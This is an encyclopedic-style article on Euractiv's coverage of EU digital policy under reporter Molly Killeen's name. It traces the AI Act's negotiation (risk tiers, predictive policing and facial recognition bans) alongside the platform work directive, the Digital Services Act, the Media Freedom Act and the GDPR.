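# Molly Killeen's Euractiv reporting on the EU AI Act negotiations

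## The reporter, the news outlet and the proposed law

Molly Killeen is a former technology reporter at Euractiv, a news outlet that covers European Union (EU) politics and policy. Killeen reported on EU digital policy, including the early negotiation of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, put the Act forward in April 2021. The European Parliament (the elected chamber) and the Council (the member governments) spent about three years amending and adopting it, and it came into force in August 2024.

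Euractiv publishes staff profiles only for senior editors, so they don't include Killeen's start date, end date or later job. The dates of Killeen's time there would have to come from bylines, and without them they remain unknown. Under Euractiv's *Editorial Standards & Policies*, the author's name always appears between the headline and the text, so a byline is good evidence that Killeen wrote an article, alone or with the others named. An unsigned newsletter or podcast episode is much weaker evidence, because it can show what the technology team was following in a given week but not who did the reporting. An article under someone else's name is no evidence about Killeen, even if its subject and month fit.

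### Euractiv and its readers

The French media publisher Christophe Leclercq founded Euractiv in 1999, and the newspaper group Mediahuis bought it in 2023, according to Lingua Sinica's short profile, *Euractiv*. The profile puts the staff at about 50 journalists. The newsroom divides its policy coverage into eight "hubs", including technology, health, transport and agriculture.

Euractiv consistently draws the most readers from Belgium, the UK, Germany, France and the US. It says its policy coverage is of most interest to people who are directly involved in a policy field or whose work is affected by it. For an article on a draft technology law, that presumably means officials, lobbyists, lawyers, campaigners and the staff of the companies affected. These readers already know what a committee amendment is and want to know what it contains and who is likely to vote for it.

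This helps to explain the policy at the head of Euractiv's standards, which is to cover EU policy "upstream of decisions" and summarise the issues without taking sides. Covering policy upstream means writing about drafts, amendments and negotiating positions while people can still change them. A general newspaper might report on a law twice, when the Commission proposes it and when the Parliament passes it. Euractiv's policy gives it reason to cover the months in between, when most of the text gets settled and few outsiders are watching.

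The Trust Project's *Euractiv Media Network* gives the same account of the policy. The Trust Project is a consortium of news organisations that sets transparency standards for journalism, but its profile closely follows Euractiv's own wording, so it adds little independent confirmation. The version of the standards that lists Luca Bertuzzi as technology editor names Mediahuis as the owner, so it dates from 2023 at the earliest, when negotiations on the AI Act were already well under way. Euractiv kept the same wording in 2024, which suggests a settled policy but doesn't prove that the same text was in force in 2021.

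The phrase "without taking sides" also needs some qualification, because Euractiv declares itself pro-European. It supports European integration and wants its content, including criticism, to help advance Europe. The neutrality it promises is between the parties to a policy dispute and doesn't extend to whether the EU is a good idea. A reader might reasonably expect an article on the AI Act to be even-handed between an industry association and a privacy campaign, but to give less attention to whether the EU should be legislating on AI at all.

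About 85% of Euractiv's funding is private and 15% public. The private share includes income from events and from sponsored content, which Euractiv labels. Its standards forbid favours to sponsors and require journalists to pass any approach from a sponsor to the commercial team. These rules are sensible, but readers can judge whether an article follows them only from the article itself, by looking at what it puts first, whom it quotes, and whose account of the stakes it adopts.

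Even then, the reporter isn't the only person responsible. At least two editors check every Euractiv article. The editor of the relevant hub checks the facts, then a second editor reviews structure, grammar and style and does some further checking. A third sometimes reads it before publication. An article that leads with a warning from campaigners may therefore reflect an editor's decision as much as Killeen's, and readers can't tell whose decision it was from one article. A pattern across many bylined articles would be better evidence about the reporter, especially if colleagues on the same team wrote differently.

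Euractiv says it rarely uses unnamed sources, and allows them only where important facts could not otherwise come out or where naming the person would endanger or seriously harm them. An editor must agree, and the reporter should look for someone willing to speak openly. These rules matter more in coverage of unfinished laws than of finished ones, because EU negotiators often work behind closed doors.

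### The technology team

Luca Bertuzzi edited the technology hub and managed a team spread across Brussels, Paris and Berlin. According to the staff profiles, Oliver Noyan joined in 2021 and reported on technology from Berlin before becoming editor of the German edition, while Théo Bourgery-Gonse covered technology and economics from Paris, with a focus on the gig economy. Eliza Gkritsi, who became technology editor, joined in March 2024, after the AI Act negotiations had ended.

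The team published its reporting in articles under named authors. On Euractiv's Friday podcast, *The Tech Brief*, it often spent half an hour or so on one subject with an outside expert, who explained what the news meant. In a September 2022 episode, Charlotte Siegmann of Oxford University and Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI discussed whether other countries would copy the AI Act. Other episodes that summer covered computer chips, data protection and the EU's new rules for online platforms.

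The feed credits its episodes from the summers of 2021 and 2022 to Euractiv as a whole. These episodes, and a team newsletter that carries no names, show that the team was following the AI Act along with several other digital laws, but they don't show what part Killeen had in the coverage.

### The AI Act as proposed

The Commission published its proposal on 21 April 2021. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), an early legal analysis, describes rules on developing, selling and using AI systems that vary with a system's characteristics and risk. It says the Commission adapted the checks that enforce these rules from EU product safety law. Under the proposal, the maker of an AI system, much like the maker of a lift or a toy, has to show that it meets set requirements before putting it on the market.

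The proposal ranks AI systems in four tiers, mostly by their use rather than their underlying technology. Face recognition that unlocks its owner's phone may share much of its software with face recognition that lets police scan a crowd, but the two fall into different tiers.

- **Prohibited practices.** The proposal bans a few uses outright. One example is a public authority that scores people's trustworthiness from their social behaviour and then treats them badly in some unrelated context.
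- **High-risk systems.** The proposal allows these only if they meet requirements on matters such as data quality, documentation, human oversight and accuracy. Software that ranks job applicants is an example.
- **Systems with a duty of transparency.** People must know what they are dealing with. A chatbot, for example, has to make clear that it is a machine, unless that is obvious.
- **Everything else.** A spam filter can go on sale with no new obligations, though the proposal encourages voluntary codes of conduct.

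The top tier was narrower than it looks. Computer Weekly's *Ban predictive policing systems in EU AI Act, says civil society* lists the four banned uses of AI: distorting people's behaviour, exploiting the vulnerabilities of particular groups, scoring individuals, and real-time remote biometric identification of people in public. Critics had told the magazine that the proposal banned such uses only if they caused physical or psychological harm, and still allowed them in law enforcement. The text did make harm a condition of the first two bans, but the ban on scoring depended on unjustified or out-of-context treatment. The biometric ban applied specifically to law enforcement, with exceptions such as searching for a missing child.

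A system was high-risk if it was a safety component of a product that already needed an outside check under EU law, or was such a product itself, as with some medical devices and machinery. It was also high-risk if its use was on a list of sensitive uses in areas such as education, employment, border control and policing. For most uses on that list, the maker could carry out the assessment without an outside inspector. A company that broke one of the outright bans could be fined up to €30 million or 6% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was higher.

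Much of the argument over the AI Act was about which tier a given use belonged in. One dispute was over predictive policing, the use of data and software to forecast who will offend or where crime will occur. The proposal classed police systems that assess a person's risk of offending as high-risk, and so lawful under conditions. Civil society groups campaigned to move predictive policing into the banned tier, a change of a few lines of text that would decide whether police could use it at all.

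### From proposal to law

After the Commission proposes a law, the Parliament and the Council each work out its own position. In the Parliament, a rapporteur drafts a report, other members propose amendments, and the committee and then the full chamber vote. Two committees shared the lead on the AI Act, so it had two rapporteurs, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache. In the Council, officials from the member governments negotiate under a presidency that rotates among countries every six months. The Parliament and the Council then settle the final text with the Commission in closed talks called trilogues, and each formally adopts it.

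| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | The Commission proposes the AI Act |
| April 2022 | The Parliament's lead committees publish their draft report |
| 6 December 2022 | The Council agrees its position |
| 14 June 2023 | The Parliament agrees its position |
| 9 December 2023 | Negotiators reach a provisional deal |
| 13 March 2024 | The Parliament passes the AI Act |
| 21 May 2024 | The Council adopts it |
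| 1 August 2024 | The AI Act comes into force |
| 2026 | Amendments delay the high-risk rules |

Access Now, a digital rights organisation, said in its statement *EU Parliament's Draft Of AI Act* that the committees' draft report came after almost a year of delays. Reporters still had developments to cover during that first year, because governments were already rewriting the text in the Council, and campaigners and companies were trying to influence the members who would amend it. Dated bylines are needed to establish which months Killeen herself covered, because her job title doesn't show this.

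OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and its rapid spread surprised European policymakers, according to *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024). Alongside the risk tiers, they added separate rules for general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many different tasks. The 2021 proposal had no such rules. By the time the Parliament voted, the law included transparency requirements for models such as OpenAI's GPT-4, which Nover highlighted in *How to govern the unknown*. An article from 2021 or 2022 with little about such models isn't necessarily incomplete, because it has to be read against the draft that existed when it was written.

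The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, two years after the law came into force. Before then, the Commission proposed changes to simplify the law, and the Parliament backed a delay by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #99*. The Parliament's position set new dates of 2 December 2027 for high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those already covered by sector-specific EU safety law. The stated purpose was to leave time for guidance and technical standards.

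The trilogue on the delay broke down in spring 2026. Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101* traces the dispute to products such as machinery and medical devices. The centre-right in the Parliament, with German backing, wanted these products to comply with sectoral laws instead of the AI Act, but the centre-left and several member governments objected. Amendments later that year nonetheless delayed the high-risk rules. These rules, the most demanding for AI systems that the EU permits, had still not taken effect more than five years after the Commission proposed them.

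## Articles on the AI Act's early negotiation

Searches for Killeen's byline on the main AI Act disputes of 2021 and 2022 found no articles. Killeen may still have covered some of them, but none of the coverage described here is Killeen's. Campaigners' statements, draft laws and other outlets' reports document the disputes well, and any Killeen article found later would need to be checked against them.

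### The November 2021 statement

On 30 November 2021, seven months after the Commission's proposal, European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights groups, and 119 other organisations published a joint list of the changes they wanted, *Civil society calls on the EU to put fundamental rights first* (2021). Nine groups drafted the statement, including Access Now, the European Disability Forum and Fair Trials, which campaigns on criminal justice. The signatories ranged from Amnesty International to a British union for app-based drivers. The Future of Life Institute, which publishes a newsletter on the AI Act, also signed, so it was trying to change the law its newsletter covers.

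Computer Weekly's *Over 100 civil society groups call for changes to EU AI Act* reported 114 signatories, while Fair Trials' *Civil society reacts to EP AI Act draft Report* (2022) reported 123 the following spring. The list probably grew in between, so both numbers could have been correct when published.

The signatories wanted full bans on social scoring, emotion recognition, systems that predict future criminal activity, and systems that profile migrants or assess them as risks. They also wanted to ban anyone from using remote biometric identification in public spaces, whereas the Commission had proposed to restrict only its live use by law enforcement. They asked for a way to add bans later, so that the law could cover dangers not foreseen in 2021.

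The proposal put most of the duties on the makers of AI systems, but someone wrongly flagged for fraud by a welfare office's system has no dealings with its maker. The signatories therefore also wanted organisations using high-risk systems to publish an assessment of the effects on fundamental rights and to register their use in a public database. They wanted people affected to have a right to an explanation and to be able to go to court.

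The final law met some of the signatories' demands. It requires public bodies, and some private ones such as lenders that score customers' creditworthiness, to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they first use a high-risk system. It also gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions. But police and border authorities register their systems in a section of the database that the public can't see, so the law falls short of the transparency demand in the areas that worried many of the signatories most.

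At the launch, EDRi listed harms it said had already occurred in Europe: AI at the border that facilitated deportations, predictive policing that increased the over-policing of racialised communities, and fraud detection that wrongly targeted poor and migrant areas. The launch notice presents these harms as established but names no particular system, city or case. That is normal for a campaign document, but a reporter repeating the list would need to find the cases and ask the authorities concerned to respond. The notice also describes the demands as a "baseline agreement", because some signatories wanted to go further. An article that presented the nine points as everything civil society wanted would have understated the disagreement.

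### Predictive policing

A forecasting system that rates people uses information such as their criminal records, associates or home addresses. One that rates places might divide a city into small squares and use past crime reports to estimate where the next burglaries will happen, so that commanders can send patrols there.

On 1 March 2022, Fair Trials and EDRi published an open letter asking the EU to add predictive and profiling systems in policing and criminal justice to the AI Act's list of prohibited practices (the text is in Statewatch's *Civil society calls on the EU to prohibit predictive and profiling AI*). Computer Weekly counted 38 signatories at publication, though EDRi's *Civil society calls on the EU to ban predictive AI systems* (2022), dated the same day, has more than 40. The count was 41 on 3 March in the Law Society of Ireland's *Call for ban on use of AI systems in law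 enforcement* (2022) and 45 on 26 April in Pingen's *45 Civil Society Organisations Call for Prohibition of Predictive and Profiling AI* (2022). The Council of Bars and Law Societies of Europe was among the early signatories, so the letter had support from the legal profession as well as digital rights groups.

The campaigners' main argument, as Pingen summarises it, was that the records used to build these systems are often biased, so the systems will reinforce discrimination. If police have patrolled one neighbourhood more heavily than another, they will have recorded more offences there. Software trained on those records will rate the neighbourhood as riskier, commanders will send more patrols, and the patrols will record still more offences. The forecast can then look accurate even if the two neighbourhoods have the same amount of crime. Fair Trials' *AI Act* adds the legal objection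 that the systems infringe the presumption of innocence and the right to a fair trial.

The Parliament's lead committees gave the campaigners about half of what they wanted in the draft report of 20 April 2022. The 161-page document added predictive policing to the banned practices, but only for assessments of individuals. Computer Weekly's *EU lawmakers propose limited ban on predictive policing systems* quotes the report's reasoning that predictive policing "violates human dignity and the presumption of innocence" and carries a particular risk of discrimination. Access Now welcomed the ban the same day but objected that forecasts about places and groups remained lawful.

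Those two pieces covered the same document under different headlines. Computer Weekly used the phrase "limited ban" in its headline, while Access Now wrote that predictive policing "Is Banned" but that work remained. Computer Weekly's headline was more accurate, because a police force that used only maps of likely burglaries would not have had to change anything.

The reasons in the draft report may explain why the committees excluded systems that predict where crime will happen. The presumption of innocence protects people, and a forecast of burglary on a certain street doesn't identify anyone as a suspect. But the discrimination argument applies to both kinds of system, because people who live on that street will face more stops and searches whether or not the software names them. How much the exclusion of places matters therefore depends largely on which objection one finds more serious.

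Support in the Parliament then grew. By the eve of the committee vote in 2023, more than 50 organisations backed a ban on predictive policing, according to Fair Trials' *EU Parliament votes on major AI law*. Co-rapporteur Dragoș Tudorache had said of the practice, "We do not want it in Europe." The position the Parliament adopted that June went further than the draft report by covering assessments of groups as well as individuals and mentioning location.

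Negotiators dropped most of that extra coverage in the trilogues. Fair Trials' *Partial ban on ‘predictive’ policing and crime prediction systems* reported that the deal banned some predictions about individuals but none about places. The final ban covers systems that rely solely on profiling or personality traits to predict that a person will offend. Police may still use systems based on "objective and verifiable facts directly linked to a criminal activity", according to AlgorithmWatch's *AI Act prohibitions February 2025* (2025). In the law, this exception covers software that supports a human assessment of whether someone was involved in a crime.

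A supplier might argue that the word "solely" exempts its system from the ban because the system also uses some other kind of information. How much individual predictive policing is now illegal will depend on how regulators and courts treat that argument.

The case for police use is mostly about speed and scale. Europol, the EU's police agency, made it in a 2024 report on AI and policing, which treats predictive policing as one form of data analytics, alongside the analysis of text and openly available information. According to Biometric Update's *Europol report highlights FRT’s role in policing as civil rights concerns intensify*, AI can analyse large datasets in real time, help to prevent crime and speed up investigations. Police forces hold far more data than officers can read, and on this view it would be irresponsible to leave it unused. This is a reasonable argument for analysing data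 in general, but the benefits Biometric Update describes are potential ones. The objection about biased records also still stands, because analysing skewed data faster still gives skewed results.

### Facial recognition

The argument over live facial recognition was about the exceptions to the Commission's proposed ban on police use in public. Biometric Update's *Proposed facial recognition ban in EU doesn’t go far enough* reported that a panel of EU politicians, officials and campaigners argued in September 2021 for sharply reducing them. It also described how a Finnish police child exploitation unit used Clearview AI for a month, after officers heard about it at a 2019 meeting hosted by Europol. Clearview matches a photograph against a huge collection of faces gathered from the internet. The case illustrates why the issue was hard, because few people would object to the unit's purpose,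 but the tool depended on photographs of people who had never agreed to be in a police search.

In June 2023 the Parliament voted to remove the exceptions and ban live facial recognition in public spaces completely. *EU’s landmark regulation of AI risks compromising public safety* (Jacques, 2023), an article in a magazine for police officers, reported a former UK Surveillance Camera Commissioner's warning that this "blanket ban" put public safety at risk. It described the Parliament's text as a full ban on AI for biometric surveillance, emotion recognition and predictive policing. That was too sweeping, because the text still let police search recorded footage for serious crimes with a judge's permission, and it banned emotion recognition only in certain settings, such as workplaces and schools.

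The campaigner Jakubowska (2023) warned that some lawmakers might use the AI Act to claim credit for protecting human rights while undermining them. The warning appeared in *The EU wants to make facial recognition history*, an opinion piece published that November during the trilogues.

Member governments had been working for wider police powers since at least the previous year. Investigate Europe's *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European artificial intelligence regulation* draws on minutes from Coreper, the committee where governments' ambassadors prepare the Council's decisions, and on interviews with people who were present. The minutes show France pressing its demands on 18 November 2022, less than three weeks before the Council agreed its position. They are stronger evidence than public statements because they record what a government asked for in private.

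The final AI Act excludes systems used only for national security, and governments have considerable say over what that term covers. Investigate Europe concluded that police with national security concerns could now freely use AI surveillance on climate demonstrations or political protests. "Freely" is too strong, because national constitutions and the European Convention on Human Rights still limit what police can do at a protest.

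The outcome was closer to the Commission's proposal than to the Parliament's position. Police may use live facial recognition in public to look for missing people and victims of certain crimes, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to find suspects in listed serious crimes. They normally need approval from a court or an independent authority first. The campaigners did win something on Clearview. AlgorithmWatch lists scraping face images from the internet or CCTV as a banned practice and gives Clearview as an example.

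### The definition of AI and the Council's drafts

The definition of AI attracted less public attention than facial recognition, but every other rule depended on it, because neither the bans nor the high-risk requirements apply to a system that isn't AI under the law. The Commission proposed a broad definition that covered machine learning, systems built on logical rules, and statistical methods. *The EU Needs An Artificial Intelligence Act That Protects Fundamental Rights*, signed by Access Now and other groups in November 2021, asked lawmakers to keep it broad. The fraud example illustrates the signatories' reasoning, since a family that loses its benefits is no better off if the software used a simple formula instead of a neural network.

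Critics objected that a definition this broad would cover a lot of ordinary software. In December 2022 the Council dropped the statistical methods, saying it wanted to separate AI from simpler systems. Others, including the Parliament's industry committee, preferred the definition from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, which describes what a system does instead of listing techniques. The final law largely follows that approach. It covers systems that infer from their inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions, and its preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written entirely by people. The law therefore leaves out the simplest formulas, which the campaigners had wanted it to cover because some can harm a benefits claimant just as much.

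The Council reached its position through a series of compromise texts, in which the country holding the presidency redrafted the law after each round of comments. These texts are laborious to read. In one passage, the Council of the EU's *AI Act third Presidency compromise* (2022) replaces "digital sovereignty" with "open strategic autonomy", a phrase governments had already approved elsewhere. The next paragraph explains that the drafters thoroughly revised Article 41 to limit the Commission's discretion.

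The second change was much more important. Article 41 lets the Commission write technical specifications for high-risk systems, and a maker that follows them is presumed to comply with the law. Requirements such as "accuracy" are vague until someone turns them into tests, so whoever writes the specifications has considerable influence over what the law requires. The November 2021 signatories had seen the same problem with standards bodies, where industry is well represented. They wanted those bodies to handle only genuinely technical questions, and they wanted civil society to have a place in the process. Under the final text, the Commission can write specifications only in certain cases, such as when the standards bodies miss their deadline or their standards do too little to protect fundamental rights.

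## Articles on other EU digital laws

The searches also found no article with Killeen's byline on the EU's other digital laws, so all the coverage described here is by other people. This is weak evidence about what Killeen covered, because the searches returned no Euractiv pages from 2021 to 2023 and there was no separate search on data protection. Most of these laws were being negotiated at the same time as the AI Act, so articles about them also need to be compared with the drafts of the time.

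| Law | Proposed | Final vote | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | January 2012 | April 2016 | May 2018 |
| Digital Markets Act | December 2020 | July 2022 | May 2023 |
| Digital Services Act | December 2020 | October 2022 | August 2023 for the largest platforms, February 2024 for the rest |
| Platform work directive | December 2021 | October 2024 | 2 December 2026 |
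| European Media Freedom Act | September 2022 | March 2024 | August 2025 for most provisions |

### Platform work

The platform work directive covers people who find work through an app, such as couriers and drivers. When a customer orders a meal, software decides which courier gets the offer and what it pays. These decisions may depend on each courier's distance, customer ratings and how often they have turned jobs down. The software may also suspend a courier whose ratings fall or whose trips look fraudulent. Couriers usually can't see the reasons for these decisions. The Japan Times (2024) reported complaints from Uber and Deliveroo workers that these tools could hand out jobs and ratings seemingly at random and deactivate accounts.

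The main safeguard under debate was human involvement. The Commission's proposal let workers ask for a person to review important automated decisions. The final directive goes further by requiring a person to make any decision to suspend or close an account. The worker is entitled to written reasons and can request a review, and the platform must respond to the request within two weeks.

How much this helps depends on what the person actually does. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal heard the cases of several drivers whose accounts Uber had closed over alleged fraud. Uber said its staff had been involved in the decisions, but the court found their role was little more than symbolic. An employee with hundreds of flagged accounts to review will probably approve most of what the software suggests. Privacy International, which campaigned on the directive, notes that it requires reviewers to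 have adequate resources, competence and authority, which a court can at least check.

The directive also bars platforms from processing data on workers' emotional or psychological state or personal beliefs, and from collecting data while they are off work.

Governments argued much harder over employment status. Many platforms treat their couriers as self-employed, which generally means the couriers have no right to a minimum wage or paid holiday. The Commission proposed to presume that a worker was an employee if the platform met two of five tests of control, such as setting pay or supervising the work electronically. Platforms replied that many couriers like choosing their own hours and that a broad presumption would leave some of them without work. Member governments failed to approve a first deal in December 2023 and a second in February 2024, but accepted the second the following month.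 The final text kept the presumption, and a platform that disputes it has to prove that the worker isn't an employee. But the text dropped the shared EU tests, so national law decides what counts as control.

The Japan Times called the deal that governments accepted "watered-down" and said it fell short of unions' demands, but it opened with algorithmic management, where the unions had done better. An article that opened with employment status could have presented the same deal, just as accurately, as a defeat for the unions. Anyone comparing Killeen's coverage with a colleague's would need to check which half of the directive each article covered first.

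*Improving the working conditions of platform workers* (Pape, 2022), a briefing from the Parliament's research service updated in January 2025, describes the directive's rules on algorithmic management as the EU's first for the workplace. The rules apply whether or not a worker counts as an employee, so a courier who is not classed as one can still challenge a closed account.

Each country has to write a directive's aims into its own law, so the protection a courier gets will vary from country to country, perhaps considerably. The deadline for this directive was 2 December 2026, and in March that year the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) was still pressing governments to go beyond the minimum. ETUC (2026) wanted the rights on algorithmic management to cover all workers, such as a warehouse employee whose pace of work is set by software. It also asked for fines linked to a platform's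 turnover and criminal penalties for executives who hire people as bogus self-employed workers.

### The Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act sets the duties of online platforms towards their users. To order a social media feed, software usually estimates how likely the user is to watch, share or comment on each post, then puts the posts with the highest scores first. A post that makes people angry can rank high because angry people comment. Other software looks for posts that break the platform's rules and removes them or shows them to fewer people.

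Under the law, platforms must explain the main factors behind their rankings, and the largest ones must offer a feed that doesn't rely on profiling the user. A platform that removes a post must give the user a reason, and the user can complain. The platform may use software to make the first decision, but it can't leave the complaint to software alone. Couriers have stronger protection, since a person must be involved before a platform closes their account. The difference seems reasonable, because platforms make far more decisions about posts than about workers' accounts, and losing a post is usually less serious than losing an income.

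Advertising was one of the main disputes in the Parliament, where some members wanted to ban all advertising based on tracking people's behaviour. The final law bans platforms from using profiling to target advertisements at children, and from targeting anyone based on sensitive data such as religion or health. Tracking adults for other advertising remains lawful under the Act, subject to data protection law.

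Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess each year how their services might cause wider harm, for example to elections or children's health, and pay for an independent audit. They published the first assessments and audits in late 2024. *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks* (Scott, 2025) describes how the Commission and national regulators then spent a year reviewing them to identify the most prominent and recurrent risks. This is a sensible way to begin, but because the companies write the assessments themselves, a risk that they all prefer to leave out may not look recurrent.

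The Commission issued its first fine under the law in December 2025, ordering Elon Musk's social network X to pay €120 million. Musk responded by calling for the EU to be abolished. Later that month the US government barred five people from entering the country: the former commissioner Thierry Breton and four members of organisations that work against online hate. In *Inside the far right network targeting Europe's digital rules*, Simpere (2026) describes the entry bans as retaliation and as part of a wider campaign by the Trump administration, its allies in the technology industry and US think tanks, with support from conservative groups in Brussels.

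The Commission fined X over the way it sold its blue "verified" badge, the poor state of its public archive of advertisements and the obstacles it put in the way of researchers who wanted data. Simpere describes part of this as a lack of transparency about algorithms, which is a loose description of the last two breaches. None of the three concerned which posts X allowed, so the fine has little to do with the case against the law, which is that large fines encourage platforms to remove lawful speech to be safe. That concern is fair, because a platform that risks losing up to 6% of its worldwide turnover has a reason to be cautious.

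### Media freedom and spyware

The European Media Freedom Act is meant to protect news organisations from governments, owners and large platforms. The Parliament gave it final approval by 464 votes to 92, with 65 abstentions, on 13 March 2024, the day it also passed the AI Act, according to the European Parliament's press release *Media Freedom Act*. The release first lists a ban on using spyware against journalists, then a duty on all media to disclose their owners and a check on platforms that arbitrarily restrict news content.

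The last measure continued an argument from the Digital Services Act. Publishers had wanted that law to stop platforms from removing any of their articles, but the Parliament rejected the idea in January 2022. Opponents feared that any disinformation site could call itself a news outlet to gain the same protection. The Media Freedom Act contains a weaker version, under which a very large platform must normally tell a recognised news organisation why it intends to restrict the organisation's content and allow 24 hours for a reply, but can still impose the restriction afterwards.

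Spyware such as Pegasus, made by the Israeli company NSO Group, gets into a phone through flaws in the phone's software, in some cases without the owner tapping anything. The operator can then read messages, including encrypted ones, and switch on the microphone. According to the European Parliament, both authoritarian and democratic governments have used Pegasus, sometimes without judicial oversight, and its targets include journalists, lawyers, judges and politicians.

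In Greece, researchers found that a similar program called Predator had infected the phone of the financial journalist Thanasis Koukakis in 2021. The Greek government denied using Predator, but it later emerged that the national intelligence service had tapped his phone by ordinary means on national security grounds.

The Parliament set up a committee of inquiry into spyware on 10 March 2022, with Jeroen Lenaers as chair and Sophia in 't Veld as rapporteur. According to the European Parliament, the committee spent 14 months on hearings, studies and fact-finding missions, and adopted its report on 8 May 2023. It couldn't force governments to give evidence, and several told it very little. The full Parliament adopted non-binding recommendations that June, but by the end of 2025 the Commission had not proposed a general law on spyware.

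The Media Freedom Act fills part of that gap for journalists. Authorities can use spyware against them only when investigating serious crimes, and normally need prior approval from a judge or another independent authority. Governments, most prominently France, had wanted an explicit exception for national security, as they did in the AI Act, but the negotiators left it out of the article on spyware. This was a gain for journalists, although governments may still argue that the EU treaties leave national security to them. A case like Koukakis's would test that argument, because the tapping was justified on national security grounds.

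Most of the Act has applied directly in all 27 member countries since 8 August 2025, according to Esade's *The European Media Freedom Act*. It covers Euractiv and Mediahuis. A Euractiv article about the law, whoever wrote it, therefore partly concerns the publisher's own interests, and readers could fairly expect Euractiv to disclose this. The same applies to an article on the publishers' campaign over the Digital Services Act.

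### Data protection

The GDPR, the EU's general law on personal data, had applied since 2018, so by 2021 the main questions were how well regulators enforced it and how it would fit with the new laws. A December 2021 episode of Euractiv's podcast covered how it would fit with the Digital Markets Act, which puts extra duties on "gatekeepers", the few companies that control access to large online markets. The guest was Bojana Bellamy, president of the Centre for Information Policy Leadership, a think tank funded by companies.

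The Digital Markets Act requires gatekeepers to get a person's consent before combining their data from different services, and the GDPR defines valid consent. Meta offered Facebook and Instagram users a choice between agreeing to personalised advertising and paying a monthly fee. In April 2025 the Commission fined Meta €200 million, finding that this gave users no real choice because Meta offered no free version that used less of their data. Meta later agreed to offer one from January 2026.

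In the seven episodes from mid-January to the end of February 2022, every outside guest came from a company or an industry group, including a policy director at IBM, a founder of the messaging company Element and the head of a publishers' association. Civil society was better represented in the summer of 2024, when one guest was Max Schrems, founder of the privacy group Noyb. Podcast guests are weak evidence of whom Killeen quoted in articles, and seven weeks is a short period. But the difference suggests that campaigners may have had more space in some months than in others, so it would be useful to count whom Killeen quoted in any articles found later.

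Schrems was there to discuss 11 complaints that Noyb had filed against Meta's plan to train AI models on users' public posts. Meta paused the plan the same week, citing a request from the Irish regulator. The legal question was whether Meta needed users' consent or could rely on its own "legitimate interest" and let people opt out. Meta went ahead on the basis of legitimate interest in May 2025, after a German court refused to stop it. That November the Commission proposed amending the GDPR to confirm that companies can rely on legitimate interest to train AI, which would settle much of the argument in Meta's favour.
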